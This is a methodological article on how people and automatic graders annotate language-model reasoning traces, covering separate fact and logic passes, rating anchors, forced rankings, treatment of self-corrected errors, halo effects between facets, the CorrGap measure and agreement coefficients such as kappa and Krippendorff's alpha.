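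The medical scheme's third skill, reading, covers errors that have no obvious place in the idiom study. A false premise about the sentence itself, such as Grandad being out fishing, would count as incorrect reading. How often a separate label for reading is useful depends on the subject. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts the errors in traces from early-2025 models. In physics, chemistry and biology, understanding errors (20.4%) were slightly more common than knowledge errors or reasoning errors (17.3% each). On general reasoning problems, 43% were reasoning errors and 19% were comprehension errors.

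### Separate passes

Jacovi and colleagues used separate annotation tasks to check whether the facts in each step were true and whether each inference followed. Checking a fact involves reading a source paragraph closely and comparing it with one sentence, while checking the logic requires keeping the whole argument in mind. The team argues that these two ways of thinking interfere with each other and that doing one at a time takes less effort. The split also let them assign some annotators only one of the tasks, based on feedback from the pilot rounds.

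In the logic task, annotators assume that every stated fact is true. In one of the paper's examples, the model gives Texas 39.53 million people, which is far too many, and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. Annotators count this conclusion as logically correct because it follows from the two figures. The same rule would work for idioms. During the second pass, an annotator would accept that "off the hook" means "furious" and judge only what the model does with that definition.

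Annotators found a logically incorrect step in 18.5% of the answers, while 77.3% had at least one factual step that the retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs did not fully support. Both figures exclude the 18% of answers that had a step on which the annotators were badly split. A single grade combining the two tasks would have marked most answers as flawed and hidden the fact that the models' logic was much better than their sourcing.

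Chu and colleagues divided the work into four passes and revealed more at each stage:

1. Annotators see the question, the supplied passages and the trace without its final answer. They judge whether each substantive step follows from the passages or from earlier steps.
2. With the same material, they judge whether the trace as a whole pursues what the question asked. The team calls this alignment.
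3. They see the model's answer and judge whether the trace establishes it, taking the claims in the trace as given. The team calls this closure.
4. They see the gold label and judge whether the answer is correct, and whether the trace would have been enough to establish the gold answer.

Two of six annotators labelled each of the 2,598 responses, and no annotator saw more than one response to the same question. The two disagreed on almost a third of the responses, and a seventh person settled those cases. Before the annotation, two screeners had checked 1,300 questions against their passages and gold labels, and a third screener resolved disputes. The team dropped 434 questions, mostly because they were ambiguous or their passages lacked a necessary link. Similar screening would probably have removed many of the faulty gold labels in Phelps and colleagues' study.

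One response shows the value of judging the whole trace as well as the steps. The model was asked whether *Please Give* or *Moonstruck* has the director who was born first. It correctly gave each director and year of birth, concluded that the director of *Moonstruck* was born first, and then answered *Please Give*. A grader who checks one step at a time finds no error. In 145 responses, every step was sound but the whole trace failed: 51 pursued the wrong target, 69 established the gold answer and then gave a different one, and 25 stopped short of establishing the gold answer. More often, in 371 responses, at least one step was unsound, yet the trace addressed the question and supported the answer it gave.

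Deriving a label for the whole trace from step labels also penalises length. Chu and colleagues count a trace as sound only if every step is. About 8% of steps were unsound, but 21% of responses had at least one unsound step. The responses averaged about five steps. If 8% of steps failed independently, a fifty-step trace would pass less than 2% of the time. Errors tend to cluster, so the real figure would be higher, but few long traces would pass.

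Soundness in this scheme covers both facts and inferences, which the idiom study tried to separate. The annotators therefore also chose a reason for each unsound step. Of 936 unsound steps, 640 contained an unsupported factual claim or a misjudgement of what the passages establish. The other 296 contained an invalid inference, a miscalculation or a misapplied condition. When both annotators called a step unsound, they chose the same reason out of five 82% of the time. Zheng and colleagues had thought a similar distinction intractable, but the task was easier here because the relevant facts were in the passages and the models wrote short numbered steps with their longer thinking mode switched off.

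Separate passes do not guarantee independent judgements when the same person does all of them. Of the responses with an unsound step, 26% also failed alignment, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The annotators may have carried a bad impression from the first pass into the second, or models that lose track of the question may also make more unsupported claims. The closure results favour the second explanation, because a bad impression should have widened the gap there too, but closure failed in 6.7% of responses with an unsound step and 4.8% of the rest. Giving each pass to different people, as the design of Jacovi and colleagues allows, would be a better safeguard.

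### Anchors and levels

Lei and colleagues wrote a description for each level of their relevance scale. In summary:

| Score | When it applies |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing in the text is relevant to the question. |
| 2 | The text is mostly boilerplate or only loosely related. |
| 3 | The text is on topic but only restates, defines or asserts something. |
| 4 | There is at least one piece of evidence, comparison, calculation or inference specific to the question. |
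| 5 | There are several connected steps or a developed derivation. |

The sample contained 600 responses, 198 of which had no text before the answer. Five annotators each read the other 402. They scored each text for relevance and put it into one of five categories: generic or off-topic, paraphrase only, relevant but without inference, explicit reasoning, or unclear. They also copied out the words that supported their choice. When the models' thinking mode was off, the annotators found explicit reasoning in 4% of responses to yes-or-no questions, 30% for multiple choice and 100% for open-ended questions. When the models were also prompted to answer without reasoning, the rates were 0%, 12% and 57%.

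Agreement was very high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92 for relevance and 0.87 for the categories (1 would be perfect). Jacovi and colleagues report 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for logic. The anchors probably contributed to the high agreement, because an annotator who gives a 4 must be able to point to a calculation, an inference or something similar. In the idiom study, by contrast, "good reasoning" requires "mostly correct" connections, so the annotator has to find the connections, judge each one and decide how many are enough.

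The comparison makes the anchors look better than they are, though, because neither scale in *Thinking Inertia* requires a judgement of correctness. A wrong calculation counts as much as a right one. Seeing that a trace contains an inference is much easier than seeing whether the inference is valid, and no choice of wording will remove that difference.

The annotators made the relevance and category decisions separately, but the definitions overlap. Level 3 closely resembles "relevant but without inference", and levels 4 and 5 usually involve explicit reasoning. Scores defined this way will rise and fall together however carefully people apply them. To keep understanding separate from reasoning validity, the anchors for understanding need to refer to the trace's interpretation of the phrase, and the anchors for reasoning to the inferences drawn from that interpretation and the context.

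How many levels a scale should have is less clear. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators labelled 18 traces for coherence, type of error, correctness of the answer and the first false step. A single coherence value made up 92.2% of 103 judgements, and two of the error types made up 74.5% of 98. The team dropped coherence and error type from the final form.

A lopsided label can still be worth keeping if the sample is large. Alignment held in 93% of the responses that Chu and colleagues studied, and the 190 exceptions were an important part of their findings. The pilot, by contrast, had about eight exceptions for coherence. A team with 300 traces, like the idiom study, can support fewer levels than a team with 2,598. Before the main grading begins, the smaller team should merge or redefine any level that annotators hardly used in the pilot.

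Each added level also creates another boundary on which annotators can disagree. Jacovi and colleagues reviewed the factual steps on which their annotators agreed least. The label definitions, which required annotators to distinguish between full, partial and no support, contributed to the difficulty in 24% of these steps, nearly as often as questions about world knowledge (26%).

### Ranking instead of scoring

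Kang and colleagues used rankings instead of levels for two of their facets. Ten annotators saw 100 questions about images, each with three traces from models trained in different ways. They ranked the three traces for grounding in the image and again for coherence, with no ties. They also rated from 1 to 5 how much they would trust the final answer based on each trace.

| Training method | Ranked first for grounding | Ranked first for coherence | Mean trust |
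|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 14.2% | 29.4% | 3.18 |
| VPPO | 23.7% | 30.1% | 3.34 |
| RECAP | 62.1% | 40.5% | 3.87 |

RECAP, the team's own method, led by a wide margin on grounding and a much smaller one on coherence, so the annotators were evidently not just repeating one overall ranking. Rankings also have the advantage that people do not need a shared idea of what counts as "good", only of which trace is better.

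However, a forced ranking doesn't show how good each trace is in absolute terms. Three excellent traces and three terrible ones receive the same ranks, and two equally coherent traces must still be ranked differently. Forced ranking suits a comparison of training methods on the same questions, but Phelps and colleagues could not have used it to measure how often a model defines an idiom correctly.

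Before starting, each annotator had to rank five practice samples and reach a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 with the reference rankings. The idiom study could have copied this sensible precaution with little effort. Five samples are enough to catch someone who has misunderstood the instructions, but not to show that people will agree on hard cases. On the main task, the annotators' agreement, measured with the related Fleiss' kappa, was 0.55 for grounding and 0.48 for coherence.

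The interface hid the gold label, and the instructions told annotators not to infer grounding from the final answer. Annotators could presumably see that answer, since the trust question refers to it. Lei and colleagues were stricter and removed the final answer, though a trace often reveals its conclusion before the end. Hiding the answer helps little with idioms, so an anchor that doesn't refer to the answer is better protection.

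### Missing, wrong and undecided

The idiom study scores a missing definition the same as a false one, and two other studies make similar choices. Liévin and colleagues use a single mark for "incorrect or insufficient knowledge", and Lei and colleagues give an empty text the same relevance score as an irrelevant one.

Jacovi and colleagues used separate labels for "unsupported" and "contradictory" steps. In a follow-up, they checked 40 steps that the retrieved paragraphs neither supported nor contradicted, and found that 21 were true and 19 were false. If they had treated every unsupported step as an error, they would have marked about half of this sample wrong even though the claims were true.

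Two studies give annotators a separate label for their own uncertainty. *Thinking Inertia* uses "unclear". In *ARBOR* (2026), which presents a method for locating failures in long traces, four language-technology researchers checked the steps that automatic methods had flagged and could answer "undecided". They confirmed 110 of the 176 flags on which they reached a decision. Without the "undecided" option, they would have had to guess on the flags they left undecided, and those guesses would have looked like ordinary verdicts.

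An understanding scale therefore needs two unranked labels. "Not shown" applies when the trace never states or implies a meaning for the phrase, and "cannot tell" applies when it includes something the annotator can't interpret. Neither belongs below "inaccurate definition", because neither is evidence that the model has the meaning wrong. A report should give a separate count for each.

### Errors that the model corrects

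Most of these schemes suit short traces. The answers in REVEAL have 3.4 steps on average. The traces that He and colleagues collected in early 2025 averaged about 4,400 tokens and had too many steps to label one at a time, so the team divided each trace into sections, 16 on average. In traces this long, a model often makes a mistake, then identifies it and changes its approach, so a grading scheme needs a rule for such cases.

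The rule that takes the least work is to stop at the first error. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), annotators marked each step as correct or incorrect and skipped everything after the first incorrect one, so the labels don't show whether the model recovered. Jacovi and colleagues similarly leave the correctness of later logical steps undefined once one has failed. Stopping at the first error is reasonable in a chain of three or four steps, where the later ones usually depend on the mistake, but in a long trace step 40 may not depend on step 3 at all.

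Yeadon and colleagues had their annotators read the whole trace and record the earliest false claim, even if the model later repaired it. Exploration did not count as an error. A model could apply conservation of energy correctly, find that it didn't help and drop it without penalty, but applying it incorrectly counted as a false step. The team settled on this rule after the pilot, where the treatment of exploration had caused the most disagreement in discussion. They chose the first false step over the most damaging one because judging what caused the final answer is a second, less reliable task.

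This rule gives a clear target for testing automatic monitors, which was the purpose of the study. It works less well as a grade for reasoning, because many of the errors it catches do no harm. *ReasoningFlow* reports why erroneous steps went unused in the final answer. In 40% of the cases examined, the model had backtracked to try a different strategy, and in 33% it had checked and corrected the step. In another 10% it had rejected the assumption the step depended on.

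Recording the error and the repair separately avoids the problem. *CodeTracer* (2026) does this for software agents. In successful runs, annotators mark the trial-and-error steps that the agent later reversed or that contributed nothing. In failed runs, they identify the earliest decision that set off the failure. Annotators agreed fairly well on that decision (a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 on the runs that two people labelled). *AbductionBench* (2026) gives an automatic grader a similar rule, which people could use just as well. A step counts as an unresolved contradiction if a later step conflicts with it and the model never acknowledges the conflict. The grader counts explicit corrections separately. It does not treat added detail as a contradiction, or ruling out one option after another as a correction.

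Annotators should not give credit just because "wait" appears in a trace. He et al. found that about 68% of the reflections in their traces were useless. Their definition is harsh, since they count a reflection as effective only if it leads to the right answer. A model that catches one real error and later makes another gets no credit for the first catch. The figure also comes from models that are now old. Even so, annotators need to check what replaced the original claim.

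For reasoning validity, the best rule is probably to grade the argument that the model still relies on at the end, and to record repaired errors separately. The same rule applies to understanding, so a trace that first takes "off the hook" to mean "furious" and later corrects this would be graded on the correct definition. Readers can then use the grades to check whether the answer has good support and the record of repairs to see how often the model slips.

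This brings back some of the difficulty that Yeadon and colleagues avoided, because the annotator must decide which claims the model has abandoned. In their pilot, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a trace contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step where the first one occurred, so it would be safer to record repaired errors as none, one or several than to ask for an exact list. Some cases will still be unclear. In *ARBOR*, the annotators could not decide from the text on about an eighth of the cards that concerned abandoned lines of reasoning.

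### One trace under three schemes

Suppose a model must classify "spilled the beans" in the sentence "Tom tripped on the step and spilled the beans all over the kitchen floor". The gold label is "literal". The model writes this invented trace and then answers "literal":

1. To spill the beans is to lose your temper.
2. Tom tripped, so a pan of real beans could have ended up on the floor.
3. If the beans are real, the phrase is idiomatic.
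4. Wait, that is backwards. If the beans are real, the phrase is literal.
5. Nobody in the sentence is angry either, so the phrase is literal.

Step 1 gives a false definition of the idiom, which means to reveal a secret, and the model never corrects the error. Step 3 is a bad inference that the model corrects immediately.

| Scheme | Labels for this trace |
|---|---|
| Liévin and colleagues | Present: correct reasoning, correct reading, incorrect reasoning, incorrect knowledge. Absent: correct knowledge, incorrect reading. |
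| Jacovi and colleagues, with a dictionary entry as the source | Step 1 contradicted by the source. Step 2 logically correct, step 3 incorrect, steps 4 and 5 undefined. |
| Lei and colleagues | Relevance 5. Explicit reasoning. |

The presence marks show that the trace contains good and bad reasoning, but not that the good reasoning came last and replaced the bad. The step labels locate both errors exactly, but the repair gets no credit because it comes after a logical mistake. The relevance score is the maximum, and would be the same if the model had stuck with step 3 and answered "idiomatic".

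With the changes suggested above, an annotator would label understanding as "inaccurate definition, not corrected". Reasoning validity would get the top level, because steps 2, 4 and 5 make a reasonable case if we accept the definition. The record of repairs would show one error. If the model had left out steps 1 and 5, the remaining argument would still support "literal", and the annotator would label understanding as "not shown", which should not count against a trace about real beans.

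## Correlation studies of whether raters keep the facets apart

Grading understanding and reasoning separately is worth the extra work only if the two grades can differ. The obvious way to check is to calculate the correlation between them, which is 1 for a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 for no linear relationship. Researchers have done this for several types of text, though rarely for reasoning traces, and the results are harder to interpret than they look.

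The main difficulty is the halo effect, for which *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (Bannò, Knill and Gales, 2026) cites a 1920 paper by the psychologist Edward Thorndike. An annotator who likes a trace may give higher scores to both its definition and its inferences, which raises the correlation between the two scores. But the correlation will also be high if models that know more idioms reason better about them.

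Suppose that understanding (U) and reasoning (R) are uncorrelated across a set of traces and have equal variance. A careless annotator gives the correct facet twice the weight of the other, so the understanding score is 2U + R and the reasoning score is U + 2R. These scores correlate at 0.8. An annotator who keeps the facets fully apart would produce the same correlation on traces where U and R themselves correlate at 0.8.

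A low correlation is ambiguous too. If random error makes up half the variation in each score, a true correlation of 0.8 shows up as 0.4. The correlation also tends to be weak when one score hardly varies, for example because nearly every trace gets the top mark for understanding.

### Four scores from one grader

Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, measured correlations between facets on reasoning traces, using an automatic grader. Nine open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters answered questions from six benchmarks, four of them in mathematics. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored 13,500 of the traces from 1 to 5 on four facets:

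- Faithfulness means that the trace is consistent and makes no unjustified leaps. This is yet another use of the word, and is close to reasoning validity.
- Coherence means that each step flows from the one before.
- Utility means that the steps help to solve the problem and the calculations are correct.
- Factuality means that the claims are true and fit the problem. It covers misinterpretations, so it is the closest of the four to understanding.

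Faithfulness, coherence and utility correlated with each other at 0.90 to 0.98, while factuality correlated with them at only 0.35 to 0.61. Ranking the models by faithfulness alone gave almost the same order as ranking them by all four facets (a correlation of 0.994), so the coherence and utility scores added very little to the ranking.

Some of the overlap comes from the scoring instructions. A missing link in the argument lowers both the faithfulness score, as an unjustified leap, and the coherence score, as missing connecting logic. The scores would therefore be correlated even if the grader showed no halo effect.

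Some of the scores do look like a general impression, though. One model was asked to find the greatest common factor of 6,432 and 132 and add 11. It first gave the factor as 4, then corrected this to 12, wrote that it was confused, checked the result twice more and correctly answered 23. The grader gave this trace 2 out of 5 on every facet. A low score for utility is fair because the trace is repetitive. But the only factual mistake mentioned is in the first list of factors, which the model later corrected, so a 2 for factuality seems harsh.

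Other traces got different scores on different facets. Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model, sometimes solved a problem and then repeated itself at length. One such trace got 5 for factuality and 2 for everything else. The opposite can happen on harder science questions, where a model may reason consistently from a made-up fact.

The gap between factuality and the other three facets is encouraging for anyone who wants to grade understanding separately, but its size is uncertain. Factual errors were rare on these mostly arithmetical problems, which alone could lower factuality's correlations with the other facets. Pathak and colleagues also analysed the facets across 54 combinations of model and benchmark. If they correlated the average score for each combination, the figures are little evidence about individual traces, because a weak model on a hard benchmark will tend to do badly on every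 facet.

The grader also received the correct answer with each trace. This could produce another halo effect if a trace loses marks on every facet because its final answer is wrong.

Ten people checked the grader by labelling 50 traces each. They saw the correct answer but not the grader's scores. Across the 2,000 pairs of scores (500 traces with four facets each), the rank correlation between people and grader was 0.73. This is reasonable evidence that the grader's scores match what people think of a trace, but it doesn't show that either the people or the grader kept the facets apart, because Pathak and colleagues pooled all four. The pooled correlation could have been just as high if the people and the grader had each formed one overall opinion of a trace and written it down four times. Correlations between facets within the human scores would better show whether people kept them apart.

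Lee and Hockenmaier instead tested whether automatic graders that judge one criterion well also judge another well. On REVEAL, Jacovi and colleagues' dataset, which labels facts and logic separately, skill at judging groundedness was only weakly related to skill at judging validity. One grader was a cross-encoder, a model that reads two texts together and here checks whether one supports the other. It did well on groundedness but scored more than ten percentage points below the critic models on validity.

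On another benchmark, PRMBench, skill at judging validity correlated strongly with skill at judging coherence. The correlation between validity and utility was weaker. Graders trained to predict whether a step leads to the right answer were noticeably worse at spotting invalid steps than graders trained on validity labels.

These comparisons measure the skill of automatic graders, so they can't show whether a person's score on one facet influences their score on the other. But they fit the pattern in Pathak and colleagues' scores, where the judgements about logic correlate more closely with each other than with the judgement about facts. The split between understanding and reasoning validity is roughly the same as that split between facts and logic, so the two are a more promising pair of facets than, say, validity and coherence.

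### CorrGap

Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, devised a measure called CorrGap that tries to detect blending directly. It relies on the fact that blending does little harm when a text is equally good on every facet, but causes large errors when the facets diverge. The method has five steps:

1. Take a set of texts that people have scored on several facets, and treat the human scores as correct. Choose one facet as the target.
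2. Convert the human scores on each facet to percentiles, since people may use one scale more generously than another.
3. For each text, find the difference between its percentile on the target facet and its average percentile on the other facets.
4. Among texts with the same human score on the target facet, put the half with the larger differences in a "divergent" group and the rest in a "similar" group.
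5. Have the grader score every text on the target facet. Calculate the correlation between its scores and the human scores in each group. CorrGap is the difference between the two correlations, ignoring the sign.

Suppose a grader is meant to score understanding, and two traces are both at the 80th percentile for it. One is at the 76th percentile for reasoning and the other at the 20th. A grader that averaged the two facets would put the first trace at 78 and the second at 50, far below the correct 80. It would therefore be much less accurate in the divergent group, where the two percentiles are far apart. A grader that ignored reasoning would be equally accurate in both groups, even if the two facets were strongly correlated across the whole set.

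The fourth step gives both groups the same mix of good and bad texts. Otherwise one group might have a wider range of quality, which would raise its correlation for reasons unrelated to blending.

Li and Chaturvedi tested the measure on FactScore, a grader that should show almost no blending. FactScore splits a summary into small claims and counts how many the source document supports, so bad style should hardly affect its score. Its CorrGap was 0.05 to 0.06 with three underlying models, which was not statistically significant. A general-purpose grader scoring the same quality had a CorrGap of 0.12 to 0.22, which was significant in all three cases. Without the control in the fourth step, two of the three FactScore results wrongly became significant.

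They then applied CorrGap to ten language models grading news summaries, summaries of reviews, chat responses and stories. The models used up to three methods: giving a score directly, writing an analysis first, or holding a debate between a grader and a critic. The average CorrGap ranged from 0.12 to 0.22. Every model had a significant gap on at least some facets, and wherever the gap was significant, the grader was less accurate on the divergent texts. Larger models were generally more accurate overall but didn't reliably have smaller gaps. GPT-5.4 mini had the best combination of accuracy and independence, but its average gap was still 0.15.

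Telling the graders to ignore the other facets made almost no difference. For the three models tested, the average gap went from 0.183 to 0.186, from 0.161 to 0.163, and from 0.164 to 0.161. Removing remarks that belonged to other facets from the grader's written analysis, and then asking for a new score, helped slightly more and lowered the gap by about 0.02.

A halo effect in the human scores could distort CorrGap, because CorrGap treats those scores as correct. Li and Chaturvedi therefore compared agreement among the human annotators in the two groups. They reasoned that a halo effect would influence some annotators more than others, so agreement should be lower on the divergent texts. Agreement was similar in both groups, and they conclude that people are less likely to be affected.

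This is weak evidence about human raters, because annotators who share an impression can agree on a wrong score. The researchers also used the human scores to decide which texts were divergent. If a halo effect had pulled together the scores of a text with excellent facts and dreadful structure, that text would have been placed in the similar group and the problem would have gone unnoticed. The check is more useful for ruling out the possibility that the divergent texts are just those whose human scores contain more random error.

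### Signs of a halo effect in human scores

In *DeanLLM*, Qian, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that people blended the facets while a model separated them, which seems to contradict Li and Chaturvedi. Three researchers labelled 200 pieces of feedback that language models had written on computer science assignments, scoring each on 16 facets, including specificity, tone and factual errors. A version of GPT-4.1 that the team had trained on some of these labels then graded 2,000 pieces. Several of the human scores for different facets were positively correlated, while most pairs of model scores had correlations near zero. Qian and colleagues suggest that a halo effect explains the correlations in the human scores.

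The comparison supports little, because the people and the model graded different pieces of feedback and the model gave nearly everything top marks for content. Feedback from Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, averaged 1.99 out of 2 on the content facets. Scores that vary so little can hardly correlate with anything. Qian and colleagues give the same explanation for the weak relation between clarity and the other facets in the human data, where almost all the feedback was clear.

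The trained model also agreed only modestly with the human labels for content (a Cohen's kappa of 0.32), and a grader that scored at random would produce uncorrelated facets too. The human labels came from three researchers, who divided the remaining feedback among themselves after a shared practice round of 16 pieces. If one of them was more lenient than the others on every facet, that alone would have produced positive correlations, even without a halo effect within any single piece.

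Bannò and colleagues had much denser data on student writing. Eighty trained raters scored each of 140 English essays, most by Asian learners, on ten aspects and overall. The researchers kept the 12 most consistent raters and combined their scores into a reference score for each aspect, adjusting for each rater's strictness. They then picked one rater at random for each essay and compared that rater's scores with the reference. The table shows the rank correlations with the reference for three of the aspects, both for the randomly picked raters and for GPT-4.1.

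| Aspect | One rater's score for the aspect | One rater's overall score | GPT-4.1's score for the aspect | GPT-4.1's overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 0.737 | 0.763 | 0.848 | 0.927 |
| Logicality | 0.723 | 0.762 | 0.810 | 0.921 |
| Willingness to communicate | 0.696 | 0.750 | 0.340 | 0.910 |

A rater's overall score predicted the essay's logicality better than the same rater's logicality score did. Two open models the team tested showed this pattern for willingness but not for complexity or logicality.

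Bannò and colleagues offer two explanations. One is a halo effect, and the other is a real connection between the aspects, since students who write complex sentences are often good at organising an argument too. A halo effect is especially likely in this design because the raters gave the overall score first. Raters also agreed more about overall quality than about any single aspect, so an overall score contains less random error. Combining the 12 raters' scores removes much of that error but leaves any halo effect the raters share. The combined overall scores correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with the combined scores for these three aspects.

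The team partly addresses this by comparing the aspects within each essay. They put the ten aspects on a common scale, subtract the essay's average to remove the effect of an overall impression, and ask whether a rater can identify the aspects that are unusually weak or strong for that essay. On a measure that combines precision and recall, with more weight on precision, a single rater averaged 31 out of 100 for weaknesses and 35 for strengths, while flagging everything would score about 12. GPT-4.1 averaged 34 and 32. These scores are modest, but they show that the separate grades contain some information that the overall grade lacks.

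With only two facets, the comparison is the difference between the understanding score and the reasoning score. Differences are less reliable than the scores they come from. If the two scores have the same spread and independent errors, the reliability of the difference is (*r* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *r* is the average reliability of the two scores and *c* is the correlation between them. With *r* at 0.8 and *c* at 0.4, the difference has a reliability of 0.67. If *c* rises to 0.7, the reliability falls to 0.33, and a report that a model "understands better than it reasons" would mostly reflect noise.

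The clearest evidence that people blend facets comes from an experiment in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), in which crowdworkers checked language model responses for ten types of error. As a test, the researchers sometimes showed them a response that the same model had written for a different request. Such a response is obviously irrelevant, but its facts are no less accurate than usual.

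The instructions told annotators to judge each criterion separately where possible, and said that a correct but irrelevant response should pass on factuality and fail on relevance. The crowdworkers correctly marked the swapped responses down for relevance, but also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions. Their marks for repetition, formatting and refusal to answer did not get worse, so the halo effect applied to only some facets.

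In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues prompted the models to write in a cautious or an assertive tone. They checked a sample of the responses for factual errors themselves and compared their findings with the crowdworkers' labels.

| Tone | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
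| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Of the three conditions, the researchers found the most errors in the assertive responses, while the crowdworkers found the fewest there. The researchers' percentages are rough because they checked only 300 responses across five conditions (the other two varied the complexity of the language), but the crowdworkers clearly trusted a confident tone too much.

Tone matters for reasoning traces because models differ in how often they hesitate. An annotator may accept a false definition of "off the hook" if the model states it flatly, and doubt a correct one that follows "hmm, maybe". If tone affects the scores for both facets in this way, it will also make them correlate. Trained annotators with a dictionary should be harder to fool than crowdworkers, but these results are a good reason to test them.

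### Designs that separate a halo effect from a real correlation

The easiest test has several annotators grade both facets of the same traces. It compares the correlation between an annotator's understanding and reasoning scores with the correlation between one annotator's understanding scores and another's reasoning scores. A real link between the facets raises both correlations, while an impression that only one annotator has raises only the first. If the same-annotator correlation is 0.7 and the cross-annotator correlation is 0.4, such private impressions probably account for much of the difference.

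Phelps and colleagues could run this test on their existing labels, since three people graded both facets of all 300 idiom traces. The test would miss any halo effect that the annotators share, such as one from seeing that the final answer is right, so its estimate of the total halo effect would be a minimum.

To detect whether a shared impression affects both scores, researchers need to change one facet and leave the other alone. Hosking and colleagues used swapped responses in their experiment, and a similar swap would be easy for idioms because DICE contains literal and idiomatic sentences for the same phrase. Annotators could be shown a trace that correctly defines "off the hook" and then explains that Grandad's receiver is off its cradle, paired with the sentence about Marcus and the inspector. The definition would be as good as before but the argument would no longer fit the sentence,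 so a drop in the understanding score would mean the bad argument had affected it. Such an obvious mismatch would test whether annotators can separate the facets at all, but ordinary errors are subtler and may have a smaller effect.

Editing the traces gives a more realistic test. Starting from a good trace, a researcher would make one version with a false definition and the same inferences, and another with the original definition and a bad inference. Each annotator would see only one version of any trace, chosen at random. The average scores, on the idiom study's scale from 0 to 3, might look like this (the numbers are invented):

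| Version | Understanding | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| False definition only | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Bad inference only | 2.6 | 0.6 |

The false definition lowers understanding by 2.5 points, as it should, and reasoning by 0.5. The bad inference lowers reasoning by 2.0 and understanding by 0.2. A real correlation between the facets can't explain the 0.5 or the 0.2, because the researcher changed only one facet each time. In this example, the false definition affects the reasoning score more than the bad inference affects the understanding score, a difference that a single correlation could not show.

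The edits are hard to make well. Li and Chaturvedi chose a statistical measure partly because some qualities, such as the relevance of a summary, are hard to change in isolation. The telephone trace is an easy case because the argument about the receiver doesn't use the idiomatic meaning. If the argument in a trace is that the idiom doesn't fit because nobody has escaped any blame, changing the definition to "furious" breaks it too. The researcher would then have to change that step to "nobody is angry" and have someone else confirm that the new version is equally valid. The researcher should also choose a sentence for which the false definition still leads to the right answer, because otherwise the annotators may be reacting to the answer.

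Annotators also need to know to accept the trace's definition when they grade its reasoning, as Jacovi and colleagues required for stated facts. Otherwise, an annotator who believes that good reasoning has to start from the truth may deliberately lower the reasoning score for a false definition. The scores would look the same as those from a halo effect, but clearer instructions would fix the problem.

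## Agreement studies with several annotators

A single annotator's labels reflect both the trace and that person's habits. A low understanding score may mean that the definition was poor or that the annotator was strict, and one set of labels isn't enough to distinguish the two. Having a second annotator grade the same traces independently shows how much the labels depend on the annotator. But when two annotators disagree, neither is obviously the outlier. A third annotator gives three pairs to compare. If only two of the pairs often disagree, the person in both has probably read the instructions differently.

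Artstein and Poesio's 2008 survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, gives another reason for using more than two annotators. Two people can easily misread the guidelines in the same way, but each added annotator makes it less likely that all of them will.

Phelps and colleagues had three annotators for their idiom traces but published no agreement coefficient. If they had published one, the result could have varied considerably depending on which coefficient they chose.

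### Kappa, weighted kappa and alpha

The simplest measure is the share of traces to which two annotators give the same label. Some of that agreement is luck, though, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

kappa = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Here *a* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance. The value of *e* is the sum, over all labels, of the share of traces the first annotator gave that label times the share the second annotator gave it. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

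Suppose annotators A and B grade the definitions in ten traces as none, partial or accurate. They agree on seven (three none, two partial, two accurate). On the other three, A always gives the lower label:

- In case one, the pairs are none/partial, partial/accurate and none/accurate.
- In case two, all three pairs are none/accurate.

In case one, A uses the three labels 5, 3 and 2 times, and B uses them 3, 3 and 4 times. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.32, and kappa is 0.38 / 0.68 = 0.56. In case two, the counts are 6, 2 and 2 for A and 3, 2 and 5 for B. Chance agreement is again 0.32 and kappa is again 0.56, even though the disagreements are much worse, because kappa gives none/partial and none/accurate disagreements the same weight.

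Weighted kappa takes the size of each disagreement into account:

weighted kappa = 1 − *D* / *E*

*D* is the average distance between the two labels on the same trace. *E* is the average distance between a label drawn at random from annotator A's labels and one drawn at random from annotator B's. With quadratic weights, the distance is the square of the number of levels between the labels, so a none/partial pair counts as 1 and a none/accurate pair as 4. In case one, *D* is 0.6 and *E* is 1.46, which gives 0.59. In case two, *D* is 1.2 and *E* is 1.76, which gives 0.32.

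Quadratic weights assume that the step from none to partial is as large as the step from partial to accurate, which an ordinal scale doesn't establish. Ordinal alpha, which Krippendorff (2011) sets out in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, avoids this assumption. It has the same form, 1 − *D* / *E*, but pools the labels from all annotators and measures distance by how many of the pooled labels lie between two levels:

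distance between levels *c* and *k* = (half the labels at *c* + all the labels in between + half the labels at *k*)²

In case one, the pool has 8 none, 6 partial and 6 accurate labels. The distance from none to partial is (4 + 3)² = 49, from partial to accurate is (3 + 3)² = 36, and from none to accurate is (4 + 6 + 3)² = 169. *D* is the sum of the distances for the three disagreements divided by the ten traces, or 25.4. *E* is the average distance over all 190 pairs of labels in the pool, or 61.9.

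| Measure | Case one | Case two |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 70% | 70% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Ordinal alpha | 0.59 | 0.28 |

In case two, alpha is lower than weighted kappa mainly because alpha pools the annotators' labels to calculate chance agreement. Both forms of kappa use each annotator's own label distribution instead, so A's consistent strictness lowers them less than it lowers alpha. If B had given the lower label on one of the three traces, weighted kappa would fall to 0.25, while alpha would stay at 0.28. Artstein and Poesio recommend coefficients of alpha's type for judging whether new annotators could reproduce the labels, since a strict annotator is a real source of disagreement.

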